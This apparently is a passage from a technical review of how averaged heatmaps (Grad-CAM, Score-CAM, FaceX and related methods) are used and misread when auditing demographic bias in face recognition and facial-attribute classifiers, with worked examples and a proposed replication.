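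The similarity was 0.21 between men and women and 0.28 between light and dark skin, so the bright areas barely overlapped. A second network, Crystalface, also produced visibly different averages. These are the largest differences in the four studies, and the researchers based a training method on them. When describing the maps, they do not say how many faces they used or which score they differentiated.

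The gaps in accuracy were modest by comparison. At a false match rate of 0.01%, ArcFace recognised 92.2% of same-person pairs for men and 89.0% for women, and 91.2% for people with light skin and 88.3% for people with dark skin. The researchers' measure of bias allows a separate threshold for each group, so that the false match rate is the same in both. It therefore cannot show differences in false matches, the kind of error that differed most in the study by Serna and colleagues.

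### Nearly identical averages and unequal errors

Fu and Damer also tested ArcFace, in versions with 50 and 100 layers, but made their heatmaps with Score-CAM. They averaged the heatmaps over about 10,000 faces for each of the four groups in RFW and 5,000 for each of four similar groups in Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), far more than Serna and colleagues used. The average maps looked very similar across ethnic groups and showed no clear difference between men and women.

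Error rates differed widely between groups. On BFW, with the 100-layer network and a single threshold for everyone, the false match rate was 0.04% for Caucasian faces, 0.18% for African faces, 0.21% for Indian faces and 0.36% for Asian faces. On RFW, which has harder pairs, it was 1% for Caucasian faces and between 8% and 9% for the other groups. The average maps showed no obvious sign of what caused these gaps.

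Fu and Damer support their claim that the maps are "nearly identical" with pictures and histograms of the map values, but give no similarity score. A histogram counts how many pixels have each value and ignores where the pixels are. A map that is bright only at the forehead would have the same histogram as a map that is equally bright only at the chin. The claim therefore depends on how the maps look and can't be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.21. Still, the two findings do conflict, because maps with a similarity that low would look different to almost anyone.

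### Comparing the variation instead

Since the averages did not separate the groups, Fu and Damer compared how much the maps varied within each group. In the notation used above, the variation at a cell is the standard deviation of its values over the N faces in the group:

V(i, j) = √[(1/N) Σₙ (Lₙ(i, j) − L̄(i, j))²].

For two groups A and B, they then computed the difference

D(i, j) = |V_A(i, j) − V_B(i, j)|.

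Suppose the value at the chin is 0.4 for half the faces in group A and 0.6 for the rest, while in group B it is 0.1 for half and 0.9 for the rest. Both groups average 0.5, so their average maps are the same at the chin. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4, a difference of 0.3. The measure can therefore show a difference that doesn't appear in the average maps, although its absolute value doesn't show which group varied more.

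Compared with Caucasian faces, the largest differences in variation were around the mouth, chin and forehead for African faces, the cheeks and forehead for Asian faces, and the nose and outer corners of the eyes for Indian faces. The largest differences between men and women were at the forehead and chin. These patterns were largely consistent across both networks and both collections, so they are unlikely to be random noise.

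It is less clear what these differences mean. A region's value can vary more in one group because the network treats that group differently, or because the photographs contain more beards, hats, shadows or blur. Fu and Damer first used this kind of analysis in *Explainability of the Implications of Supervised and Unsupervised Face Image Quality Estimations* (2022), to study how a recognition network's maps vary across photographs of different quality. If one group's photographs are of lower quality, that alone might change the variation map, so a comparison of groups would need to match the photographs for quality first.

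Fu and Damer checked their results against measurements of real faces. An anthropometric study had found that the chin and the area around the mouth were among the parts of the face that differed most between African Americans and white Americans, and that the chin and forehead differed most between men and women. Research on how people judge gender from a face also pointed to the chin and brow. Fu and Damer took this agreement as confirmation that their tools are valid.

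The agreement is weaker support than it seems. The anthropometric study had no data on Asian or Indian faces, so we can check only one of the three ethnic comparisons against it. A match could also happen fairly easily by chance. If we divide the face into six regions and pick three at random, we will get both the mouth and the chin one time in five. The gender comparison is a stricter test, since two regions picked at random would be the forehead and chin only one time in fifteen.

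A larger problem is that the anthropometric study compared average face shape between groups, while the variation map compares how much heatmaps vary within each group. A group can have longer chins on average without having more varied chins. Where the two agree, the map may only reflect a difference between the faces, which would show up in the map even if the network applied the same rule to everyone.

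### What could explain the conflict

The four studies differ in almost every respect that could affect an average.

| | *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* | Serna and colleagues | *Distill and De-bias* | Fu and Damer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LightCNN-9, trained separately on each race | ResNet-50 | ArcFace, 50 layers | ArcFace, 50 and 100 layers |
| Heatmap | CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
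| Layer | Final convolutional | One filter of a middle block | Final convolutional | Fourth block |
| Score | One person in the training set | "An individual identity" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Photographs | Multi-PIE and MORPH | DiveFace | Near-frontal faces from IJB-C | RFW and BFW |
| Faces per average | Photographs of one person | 20 | Not specified | 5,000 to about 10,000 |
| Comparison | By eye | Mean brightness | Cosine similarity | By eye and histogram |
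| Result | Different | Different | Very different | Nearly identical |

*Deep Learning for Face Recognition* is the easiest to reconcile with Fu and Damer, because it compares different networks trained on different photographs. Serna and colleagues' result may be partly due to their small sample. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* found that, across nine recognition networks, the maps of two different people overlapped by only 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for two photographs of the same person. Part of that gap may come from where each face sits in the frame, and the study used a heatmap method other than Grad-CAM. But if Grad-CAM maps vary by a similar amount, an average of 20 faces depends heavily on which 20 people are in it.

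The conflict between *Distill and De-bias* and Fu and Damer is harder to explain, because both used ArcFace and a late layer. The two heatmap methods may have produced it by weighting the channels differently. Grad-CAM weights can be positive or negative, whereas Score-CAM weights are always positive and may be nearly equal. For example, if the score was a cosine similarity between embeddings, and hiding parts of the face changed it by amounts that differed by at most 0.2 across channels, the largest weight would be at most e^0.2, or about 1.2, times the smallest. The heatmap would then be close to a plain average of the feature maps and would depend little on the score.

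For example, a layer could have two channels, one that responds with a value of 1 at the eyes and one that responds with a value of 1 at the mouth, with each responding the same way to faces from group A as to faces from group B.

| Channel weights | Map value at eyes | Map value at mouth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5, both groups | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and −1, group A | 1 | 0 |
| −1 and 1, group B | 0 | 1 |

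The cosine similarity between the groups is 1 when the weights are equal and positive, and 0 when they have opposite signs, because the method drops negative values. The same layer and faces can therefore produce either published result, and this example does not show which is right. If the opposite signs reflect a real effect on the output, Score-CAM misses a difference between the groups. If the signs come from an arbitrary choice of score, the difference in the Grad-CAM maps is an artifact of that choice.

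The choice of score could also make the average maps differ. One way to run Grad-CAM on a person outside the training set is to explain the logit of the training-set person they most resemble. Women would then mostly be matched with women, and men with men, so the two average maps would be based on different people's scores and could differ for that reason alone. Using the similarity between each face and another photograph of the same person would give both groups the same kind of score.

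The photographs are a third possible explanation. *Distill and De-bias* kept only faces turned towards the camera, while Fu and Damer averaged over whole collections with varied poses. Mixed poses blur an average, and two blurred averages look more alike. But Huang and colleagues also averaged maps over RFW, using a gradient-based method, and found a large bright region for Caucasian faces and a small one for people with darker skin. RFW can therefore produce different averages for different groups under some conditions, so using RFW does not by itself explain Fu and Damer's result.

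The training data may also have played a part. The ArcFace network in *Distill and De-bias* was trained on BUPT-BalancedFace, which has a similar number of people from each of four ethnic groups. Fu and Damer's networks were trained mostly on Caucasian men. If unbalanced training made average maps differ by race, Fu and Damer should have found the larger difference, but they did not.

### Related work since 2024

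More recent studies have mostly stopped averaging Grad-CAM maps for each group. *Recognition Performance Variation Across Demographic Groups* (2024) explains decisions about pairs of photographs, which is closer to what a recognition system does. It compares five networks with different patterns of bias. For the group with the worst results, the more biased networks had heatmaps spread more widely over the face, while those of the less biased networks concentrated on the main facial features. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found a smaller bright region for darker-skinned people. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one compares networks and the other compares groups, but they show that a wide bright region is not a reliable sign of good or bad treatment.

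In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) tested bands of spatial frequency instead of regions of the face. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark in an image, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The researchers removed one band at a time from both photographs in a pair and recorded how much the similarity score changed. They scaled the results so that each pair's values added to 1, then averaged them within each of the four RFW groups.

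They trained one network on all four ethnic groups and four others with one group left out of each. Leaving out African faces lowered accuracy on African pairs from 92.9% to 80.3%. In most of the networks they examined, including the one trained on everyone, low frequencies mattered more for African faces than for the other groups, and high frequencies mattered more for Asian faces. The differences were usually larger in more biased networks.

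This is better evidence of unequal sensitivity than a difference in brightness, because the researchers changed the photographs and measured the effect on the output. But as Huber and colleagues acknowledge, a network may behave unusually on images with a band removed, because its training included no such images. The groups' photographs may also differ in sharpness or lighting, which would change how much each band matters even if the network processed all groups' faces the same way.

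*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* compares how women's and men's scores changed when the 1% of pixels that the heatmaps marked as most relevant were covered. The cosine similarity between photographs of the same person fell by 0.125 for women and 0.104 for men. As in the MORPH experiment, covering affected women's faces more, but this is a difference in how much the score fell, not in which region mattered.

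Researchers have also studied unequal errors in language models that accept images. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests such models for gender and ethnicity bias in deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Others, such as Park and He, continue to average Grad-CAM maps by subgroup in work on attribute classifiers.

### A rerun that could decide

An auditor could separate most of the explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could reasonably start with Fu and Damer's 100-layer ArcFace network and the faces in BFW, which are labeled by gender and ethnicity. For every face, they would compute a Grad-CAM map and a Score-CAM map from the same layer, with the same scaling and the same score, such as the similarity to another photograph of the same person. They would then calculate the cosine similarity between the groups' average maps.

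If the groups' averages were similar with Score-CAM but not with Grad-CAM, the heatmap method would be the main cause of the conflict. If they were similar with both, the auditor would next replace the score with the logit of the most similar person in the training set. If the averages were still similar, the auditor could switch to near-frontal faces from IJB-C, and finally to a network trained on BUPT-BalancedFace. The low similarity in *Distill and De-bias* should reappear at one of these steps. If it did not, the most likely explanation would be a detail missing from that study's description.

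The rerun would show why the maps disagree, but not which method describes the network correctly. For that, the auditor needs a network whose score has a known breakdown by region. Ozturk and colleagues built one. Their network processes each patch of the face separately and averages the results to form the embedding. If the patches of one photograph have the vectors fᵢ and those of the other have gⱼ, the contribution of patch i to the cosine similarity is

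cᵢ = Σⱼ (fᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖Σᵢ fᵢ‖ ‖Σⱼ gⱼ‖).

These contributions add up exactly to the similarity score. With patches of 56 by 56 pixels in a photograph of 112 by 112, the network was more accurate than the leading conventional networks that Ozturk and colleagues compared it with.

The auditor could average cᵢ within each group and then check whether Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, adapted to the same network, shows the same differences between groups. Either method would be wrong if its averages differed between groups whose exact contributions were alike, or if it missed a real difference in those contributions. A network that processes only patches may use faces differently from ArcFace, so the test would be better evidence about the heatmap methods than about ArcFace.

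## What have averaged maps shown in classifiers of facial attributes?

Attribute classifiers are easier to audit with heatmaps than recognition networks, because each label already has a logit from which to compute a heatmap. Researchers can also plant a bias in the training data and check whether the maps show it. Most audits of ordinary classifiers lack such a check, including the most detailed recent audit, which examines the label "attractive".

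### Four average maps for "attractive"

Park and He asked whether CelebA's "attractive" label reflects different standards of appearance for women and men. For the heatmap part of their audit, they used the ResNet-18 classifier described earlier, split the faces into four subgroups by CelebA's "young" and "male" labels, and averaged the maps of the 64 highest-scoring faces in each subgroup.

| Subgroup | Average map | Accuracy | Average precision |
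|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | Bright across the eyes, nose, lips and cheeks | 81.2% | 0.950 |
| Young men | Central, but weaker | 77.2% | 0.800 |
| Older women | Central, but weaker | 80.3% | 0.803 |
| Older men | Mainly the upper forehead, with some brightness at the hairline and clothing | 92.0% | 0.398 |

Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks faces that carry the label above faces that don't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of faces that carry the label. Park and He point out that the measure therefore depends on how common the label is in each subgroup. If 8% of older men and 80% of young women carried it, a classifier that answered "no" for every older man would be 92% accurate on that group. At those rates, the older men's average precision of 0.40 would be five times the random score, and the young women's 0.95 would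 be only about 1.2 times. The older men's lower average precision in the table therefore doesn't show on its own that the classifier is worse at ranking them.

The study has two versions, and the earlier one draws stronger conclusions from the maps. It uses them to explain the gaps in performance, arguing that the network uses consistent cues in the middle of young women's faces but falls back on the hairline, forehead and clothing for older men. The later version calls the Grad-CAM analysis exploratory and presents it as a qualitative comparison of the highest-scoring faces.

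The later reading is safer. Each map averages only 64 top-ranked faces, so the maps leave out most of the older men whom the classifier scored low, while the accuracy figures cover whole subgroups. Bright centres are also common. John and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and two related methods usually highlighted the middle of the face when applied to VGG-Face, and considered them uninformative for that reason. The weaker maps of young men and older women may simply reflect lower scores, and the network weighted its channels identically for every face.

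Park and He's maps support the brightness claim for the selected faces. They also show slightly more than that, because in this type of network each cell's value, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, is that cell's share of the logit. But nobody altered a forehead or a mouth to see whether the score changed, so the sensitivity claim remains untested.

### What the labels show without a heatmap

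In Park and He's audit, the stronger evidence for a double standard comes from the labels. They grouped CelebA's 39 labels other than "attractive" into seven bundles of labels that tend to occur together, and assigned each image to the bundle it matched best. One bundle combines youth, smiling and make-up, and another combines baldness, grey hair, a double chin, facial hair and neckties. They then used logistic regression to estimate, separately for women and men, how the odds of the "attractive" label differ between bundles.

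The coefficients in the earlier version imply these shares of faces labelled "attractive":

| Bundle | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, smiling and make-up | 75% | 28% |
| Ageing, facial hair and neckties | 6% | 10% |

Women receive the label more often overall, but their odds of receiving it fall by a factor of about 47 from the first bundle to the second, compared with 3.6 for men. The later version reports the same asymmetry. The exact figure for women is uncertain because its standard error is more than nine times that of any other bundle. Few women can have matched a bundle that includes beards and neckties, and some who did may have been mislabelled. Even so, the confidence interval for the difference between women and men is far from zero.

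This regression supports a conclusion about how CelebA's annotators applied a word, but not about what a classifier learned, because it uses no images or neural network. A network trained on these labels could learn the double standard, or a cruder rule that gives make-up the same weight on every face.

Park and He trained a second kind of model, built from decision trees, to predict "attractive" from the other labels. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. "Chubby" lowered the prediction for women and was neutral or slightly positive for men. "Eyeglasses" lowered it for women and made little difference for men. These results identify specific properties, but they come from a model that received only labels, not photographs. Park and He also fitted separate models for women and men, so the results show differences between two models, not one model applying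 different rules to each group. They describe the results as predictive associations, not causal effects.

Pale skin is one example of how poorly the three analyses agree. In the regression, it was associated with higher odds of "attractive", more strongly for men. In the SHAP analysis, it raised the prediction more for women. It did not appear in the Grad-CAM maps, which Park and He cite as a limitation of the method. Skin tone covers the whole face, so a network can use it without any single region becoming bright.

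### Blank maps for the common answer

How common each label was in training can also cause differences between average maps. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, averaged Grad-CAM maps over 10,458 frontal CelebA faces, using a ResNet-50 that predicts all 40 labels at once. They grouped the faces by the classifier's prediction and computed each map for that prediction. They also trained a second copy of the network that gave more weight to mistakes on the rarer value of each label. For eyeglasses, which appear in 6.5% of images, a mistake on a face with glasses counted about 14 times as much as one on a face without them.

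Each label had a mask drawn over the part of the image that should matter for it. The measure was the share of the map's brightness inside the mask, and a blank map counted as zero. "Attractive", "male" and "young" all used the same mask, which covered the head.

| Label | Images with the label | Ordinary network: "yes" | Ordinary network: "no" | Balanced network: "yes" | Balanced network: "no" |
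|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 51% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Male | 42% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Young | 78% | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

When the ordinary network gave the common answer, its map was often blank or bright only in the corners of the image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the constant that the last layer adds to each logit. If the constant for "eyeglasses" is −1 and the photograph adds nothing, the logit is −1 and the answer is "no". The constant has no location, so it can't brighten any part of a map. The corners rarely contain anything useful, and the network seems to have used them as a second constant. Grad-CAM itself also contributes to the effect. For faces the network classified as not bald, the share inside the mask was 0.001 with Grad-CAM but 0.158 with an element-wise variant.

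Faces in this study are grouped by the network's predicted answer, but for "young" those groups largely match a demographic subgroup. An auditor who averaged the ordinary network's maps for young and older faces would find much less brightness on the young faces' heads. Rebalancing the training cut the gap from 0.63 to 0.17, which shows that the frequency of a label can create a large difference in brightness. Without that comparison, the auditor might conclude that the network handles the two groups by different means. Label frequency doesn't explain Park and He's maps, since "attractive" is almost evenly split in CelebA as a whole and their network learned no other label.

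In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, the gender classifier's maps for faces classified as male form a narrow vertical band from forehead to mouth, brightest at the nose. Its maps for faces classified as female highlight scattered places that the paper calls random. An auditor would want to know how many women the classifier was trained on before concluding from these maps that it treats women differently.

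### Averaging by facial region

FaceX, the method by Sarridis and colleagues, averages brightness within named parts of the face instead of cell by cell. It divides each photograph into 19 regions, such as the hair, nose, upper lip and earrings, using outlines drawn by annotators or predicted by another network. For a face with heatmap G, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a region r, it computes

IoR(r) = (sum of G inside r) / (number of pixels in r),

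which is the region's mean brightness. It then averages this number over all faces that have the region and colours the result onto a drawing of a face.

Because the outlines follow each face, they identify the mouth wherever it appears in the photograph, and the analyst doesn't need to align the maps. The underlying grid is still coarse, so brightness can spill from one region into its neighbours. Sarridis and colleagues suggest enlarging the photographs to 512 by 512 pixels, which gives a ResNet a final grid of 16 by 16 cells instead of 7 by 7. The averages also cover different groups of people, since the one for the nose includes almost everyone and the one for earrings includes only people who wear them.

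To test FaceX, Sarridis and colleagues trained 12 classifiers of gender or age on subsets of CelebA in which the target matched another attribute 99% of the time. They ranked the 19 regions by brightness on test faces for which the two attributes were unrelated. In the lipstick test described earlier, the lips ranked first. Across the 12 tests, the region linked to the correlated attribute had an average rank of 2.25, compared with an expected 10 for a single region ranked at random.

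That is a real success, but the lipstick result is less informative than it looks. Sarridis and colleagues also ranked the regions for an ordinary CelebA gender classifier with no planted bias:

| Planted attribute | Region | Rank in the ordinary classifier | Rank with the planted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | Lips | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | Necklace | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | Earrings | 6 | 5 |
| Blond hair | Hair | 18 | 3 |

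The lips ranked first either way, perhaps because lipstick and gender are already closely linked in CelebA. In a gender classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by gender and race, the lips ranked 13th. Hair is the most convincing case, since adding the bias moved it from 18th to 3rd. The test photographs for the two columns were selected differently, but it is hard to attribute a jump of 15 places to that. When a classifier was trained on the same hair bias with a method designed to reduce it, the hair was considerably less bright in the averaged heatmap.

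The failures are harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, planting a correlation doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it. A low rank could mean that the heatmap missed the planted attribute or that the network wasn't relying on it. When the planted attribute was eyeglasses, the gender classifier's brightest regions were the eyes, eyebrows and nose, and the eyeglasses came sixth. The network may have relied on the glasses while the coarse map spread their brightness over the surrounding regions, or it may have learned something else from the few faces with glasses. When the researchers planted two attributes at once, the brighter region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. They suggest that the network uses whichever shortcut is easier to learn.

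FaceX also displays the brightest image patches from each region, to suggest what the network responds to there. For the lipstick-biased classifier, these patches show lips with lipstick. In another test, the researchers trained a gender classifier on photographs in which gender and race matched 99% of the time. The skin region was bright on the map, and its top patches showed mostly dark-skinned people. The patches help in forming a guess about the property, but FaceX picks them by their brightness on the map and does not change them to measure the effect on the output. MAI-BIAS's *Image explanations*, which presents FaceX results to users of an auditing tool, says the patches show "What visual features trigger this focus?", which is a property claim that FaceX does not test.

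### Comparing two labels on the same face

Group averages always compare different people. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, avoided this by comparing two maps of the same photograph, such as the map for "wearing lipstick" and the map for "male". They first scale each map so that its values add up to 1. If the scaled maps are P and Q, the overlap is

A(P, Q) = Σ PᵢQᵢ / Σ [(Pᵢ + Qᵢ) / 2]²,

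where the sums run over all cells. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no bright cell in common score 0. If P has all its brightness at the eyes and Q has half at the eyes and half at the mouth, the score is 0.5 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.8, so a fairly high score can go with maps that differ a good deal. The researchers average the scores over all the test photographs. They can also replace one of the maps with the outline of a feature, to measure how well the brightness matches it.

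*SegDebias* (2025) uses the name "Attention-IoU" for a different formula from that of Serianni and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The *SegDebias* formula measures the overlap between an outline and the smallest set of image patches that holds half of a network's attention.

Serianni and colleagues validated their measure on Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. They varied the share of training birds on the matching background from 50% to 100%, and trained 20 networks at each level. As this share rose, the overlap between the map and the bird on a balanced test set fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%. They describe these declines as nearly proportional, but they are not, since overlap fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%.

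This is the best evidence in this group of studies that an aggregated map can track a known bias. The drop in accuracy shows, independently of the heatmaps, that the networks had come to rely on the background, and the maps shifted to the background as that reliance developed. Together, these results support the claim that aggregated maps are sensitive to changes in what a network relies on. However, the background surrounds the bird, whereas competing cues on a face often fall within the same heatmap cell.

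On CelebA faces, the researchers compared each label's map with the map for "male". They also measured how strongly the classifier's predictions for the two labels were correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (either determines the other).

| Label | Strength of correlation with "male" | Overlap with the "male" map |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
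| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The lipstick map was bright at the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, much like the map for "male". *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2019) had earlier found that another lipstick classifier, with 92.9% accuracy, produced maps that were bright at the eyes and eyebrows on ten selected faces. After fine-tuning shifted the maps, the network detected lipstick that the original had missed on example faces without heavy make-up. Those misses suggest that the original relied on signs of make-up elsewhere on the face, although a few examples can't establish how often.

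The mustache result comes closest to a comparison between groups. The overlap between the "mustache" and "male" maps was 0.94 for women, 0.84 for men with a mustache and 0.82 for men without one. Serianni and colleagues infer that the network rules out a mustache on a woman largely by classifying her as a woman. That would be a form of unequal encoding, but the maps also fit a simpler explanation. A bare upper lip is evidence against both "mustache" and "male", so the two maps could overlap there even if the network used the upper lip in the same way for every face.

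The averaged heatmaps for "eyeglasses" and "male" had a high overlap score of 0.86, even though the two predictions were only weakly correlated. The researchers trained new "male" classifiers, some only on faces with glasses and some only on faces without. In the classifiers trained on faces with glasses, the bright region moved from the eyes to the mouth. They concluded that glasses had been hiding the features around the eyes that help to classify gender, and that the original overlap came from two different cues in the same place rather than a shared cue.

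For hair, they instead resampled the training data so that the correlation between "male" and each hair label ranged from −0.5 to −0.1, while keeping the number of photographs constant. As the correlation weakened, the overlap for wavy hair fell steadily, but the overlap for blond hair hardly changed. This is good evidence that the wavy-hair overlap depended on the imbalance in the labels.

Serianni and colleagues suggest that an unlabelled factor links blond hair to gender, and warn that rebalancing the labels might not remove the bias. The overlap between the "blond hair" and "male" heatmaps could also come from the eyebrows, which are among the brightest regions for "male". Eyebrow colour is usually similar to hair colour, and Sarridis and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why the eyebrows were bright in their own blond-hair test. If a network used eyebrow colour to detect blond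 hair, the two heatmaps would overlap heavily at every level of correlation between the labels, even if the network didn't use gender. Recolouring the eyebrows and measuring the change in the "blond hair" logit would test this.

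## Can two groups' maps differ when the network applies the same rule to both?

Two groups' maps can differ even when the network applies the same rule to both. Many common classifiers average each final feature map over the grid and pass the averages through one linear layer. For these networks, Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights for every face, so any difference between the groups' averaged maps before it drops negative values comes from how the filters responded to the two sets of photographs.

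A network applies the same rule to two groups, in the useful sense, if the same change in a facial feature changes the output by the same amount in both. This is the opposite of unequal encoding. In a trivial sense, a trained network always applies the same rule, because it is one fixed calculation.

### A peak that moves under one rule

As shown earlier, the Grad-CAM weight of channel k in such a network is αₖ = wₖ/Z, whatever the photograph. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. Because the weights are constant, averaging the maps of a group gives the same result as averaging its feature maps first and weighting them afterwards. For two groups Y and O, with mean feature maps Āₖ(Y) and Āₖ(O), the difference in every cell is

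L̄(Y) − L̄(O) = Σₖ αₖ [Āₖ(Y) − Āₖ(O)].

Only the part in square brackets depends on the group. A channel with a weight of zero adds nothing to the difference between the maps, however much the groups differ in it. The maps therefore differ because the photographs differ, and only in channels that count towards the score.

Suppose a layer has two channels. One responds to bare forehead skin and has a Grad-CAM weight of 0.5, and the other responds to lip colour and has a weight of 1.

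| | Forehead | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Y, forehead-skin channel | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Group Y, lip-colour channel | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Group Y, averaged map** | **1** | **0** | **3** |
| Group O, forehead-skin channel | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Group O, lip-colour channel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Group O, averaged map** | **3** | **0** | **1** |

If the lip-colour channel responds to lip colour in the same way on every face, one more unit of lip colour adds 1 to the score in both groups. The peak moves from the lips in group Y to the forehead in group O because group O's photographs show more forehead and less lip colour. An auditor who saw these maps might mistakenly conclude that the network judges group Y by the lips and group O by the forehead.

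Covering the mouth would not show whether the network applies the same rule to both groups. Under a single rule, removing all the lip colour still lowers the score by 3 in group Y and by 1 in group O, because group Y had three times as much of it. Likewise, the lipstick test described earlier shows unequal encoding only if both groups wore the same amount of lipstick to begin with.

Draelos and Carin compare the last step of such a network to a regression, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The coefficients w₁ and w₂ are the same for every case, while the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ explain the prediction for one case. Grad-CAM maps show the products, but unequal encoding is a claim about the coefficients.

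Papers use the terms "local" and "global" inconsistently for this distinction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the coefficients a global attribution and the products a local one. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a method local if it describes the effect of very small changes, and global if it describes a feature's contribution relative to a baseline. For a linear model, the 2017 definitions nearly reverse the 2025 paper's usage.

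### What overall brightness adds

In these networks the cells of a face's map add up to its logit minus the constant b. The cells of a group's averaged map therefore add up to the group's mean logit minus b, and when one group's total is subtracted from the other's, the constant cancels:

total(Y) − total(O) = mean logit(Y) − mean logit(O).

If the mean logit is 1.5 in group Y and 0.5 in group O, the cells of group Y's map must add up to exactly 1 more than those of group O's map. An auditor who reports that group Y's map is brighter overall has only restated that its average score is higher, which the outputs already showed. Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero because it had little effect on accuracy, and the cells then add up to the whole score.

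In the lip-colour example, both maps add up to 4, so the two groups have the same mean logit. The peak can therefore be in a different place for each group even when their average scores are equal. The map adds information about how the total is divided among the cells.

### Identical maps, unequal encoding

The converse is also possible. The weights of the last layer are the same for every face, but the layers below it can respond to the same lipstick differently on different faces. Let c be the amount of lipstick on a scale from 0 to 10, and let s be 1 if there are fine lines around the mouth and 0 if there are none. Suppose the value of the lip-colour channel at the mouth is

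c + 2 × max(0, c − 10(1 − s)).

Convolutional networks can easily represent functions like this because most apply max(0, ·) between layers. The channel's value is c without lines and 3c with lines.

| | Lipstick | Lines around the mouth | Channel value | Value with one more unit of lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Y | 3 | No | 3 | 4 |
| Group O | 1 | Yes | 3 | 6 |

If the forehead-skin channel is (2, 0, 0) in both groups, both averaged maps are (1, 0, 3), even though the network encodes lipstick unequally in the two groups. One more unit of lipstick raises the score by 1 in group Y and by 3 in group O.

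Shared weights rule out only the last layer as the source of unequal encoding. Earlier layers could still encode features unequally for the two groups, even if the groups' maps match.

*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) describes what may be a real case. A discriminator is a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, and its scores guide the training of an image generator. In StyleGAN3's discriminator, long hair was associated with lower scores for men, though the difference was smallest for Asian men. Black men with long hair scored lowest of any group. Long hair was also associated with lower scores for Black women, but hair length made no substantial difference for Asian and white women. The comparisons used photographs of different people, so something other than hair may have lowered the scores. If hair was the cause,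 its effect depended on the rest of the face, as the effect of lipstick does in the constructed example.

### Dropping negatives and scaling each face

Analysts usually drop negative values and often scale each map before averaging. The derivation leaves out both steps. Neither step gives any group its own channel weights, but either can create differences between the groups' averaged maps that are not present in their mean feature maps.

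Setting negative values to zero before averaging raises the mean wherever positive values from some faces would have cancelled negative values from others. A group whose faces vary more can therefore have a brighter average heatmap than a more uniform group with the same mean feature maps.

The total brightness of a displayed map also tracks the score less closely, because negative values are set to zero. Two faces with the values (3, 0, 0) and (5, −2, 0) have the same logit, but their displayed maps add up to 3 and 5. A brighter map can mean that a face contains more evidence both for and against the class.

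Scaling makes each region's brightness relative to the rest of the same face, so equal contributions to the score can look unequal. If one face has the map (1, 0, 3) and another has (6, 0, 3), the mouth contributes 3 to both scores. After scaling, the mouth is 1 on the first face and 0.5 on the second, only because the second has a brighter forehead. In the lip-colour example, the scaled maps are (0.33, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0.33), so the peak still moves.

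### When the weights vary from face to face

Whether the weights are constant depends on what lies between the chosen layer and the score.

| What follows the chosen layer | Same channel weights for every face? | Do the cells add up to the logit minus a constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the grid, then one linear layer | Yes | Yes, before dropping negatives |
| Flattening, then one linear layer | Yes | Not with Grad-CAM |
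| Several dense layers, or further convolutional layers | Usually not | Not in general |

In the middle row, Grad-CAM averages the separate weights of a channel's cells into one fixed number. The result about group differences therefore holds, but the map's cells no longer add up to the logit minus the constant, as they do in HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's element-wise variant.

The drowsiness classifier in *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* (Nomura, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) belongs in the last row. It flattens the final feature maps into 12,544 numbers and passes them through 128 hidden units before the output. A hidden unit whose value is zero for a face sends no gradient back, so the channel weights depend on which of the 128 units are active for that face.

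Selvaraju and colleagues describe a Grad-CAM weight as a "partial linearization", or straight-line approximation, of the part of the network above the chosen layer. The approximation is exact when that part consists only of averaging and one linear layer. Otherwise it holds only for small changes near the photograph.

If the weights vary, two groups' maps can differ because of the weights as well as the feature maps. Even then, the network may be applying the same rule to both groups. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, x − 2), where x is lip colour. A face with x = 1 has a gradient of 0, and a face with x = 3 has a gradient of 1. If group Y mostly has x = 3 and group O mostly has x = 1, their average weights will differ, and a small increase in lip colour will raise the score mainly in group Y. This difference meets the definition of unequal encoding, but it disappears when the auditor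 compares faces with the same lip colour.

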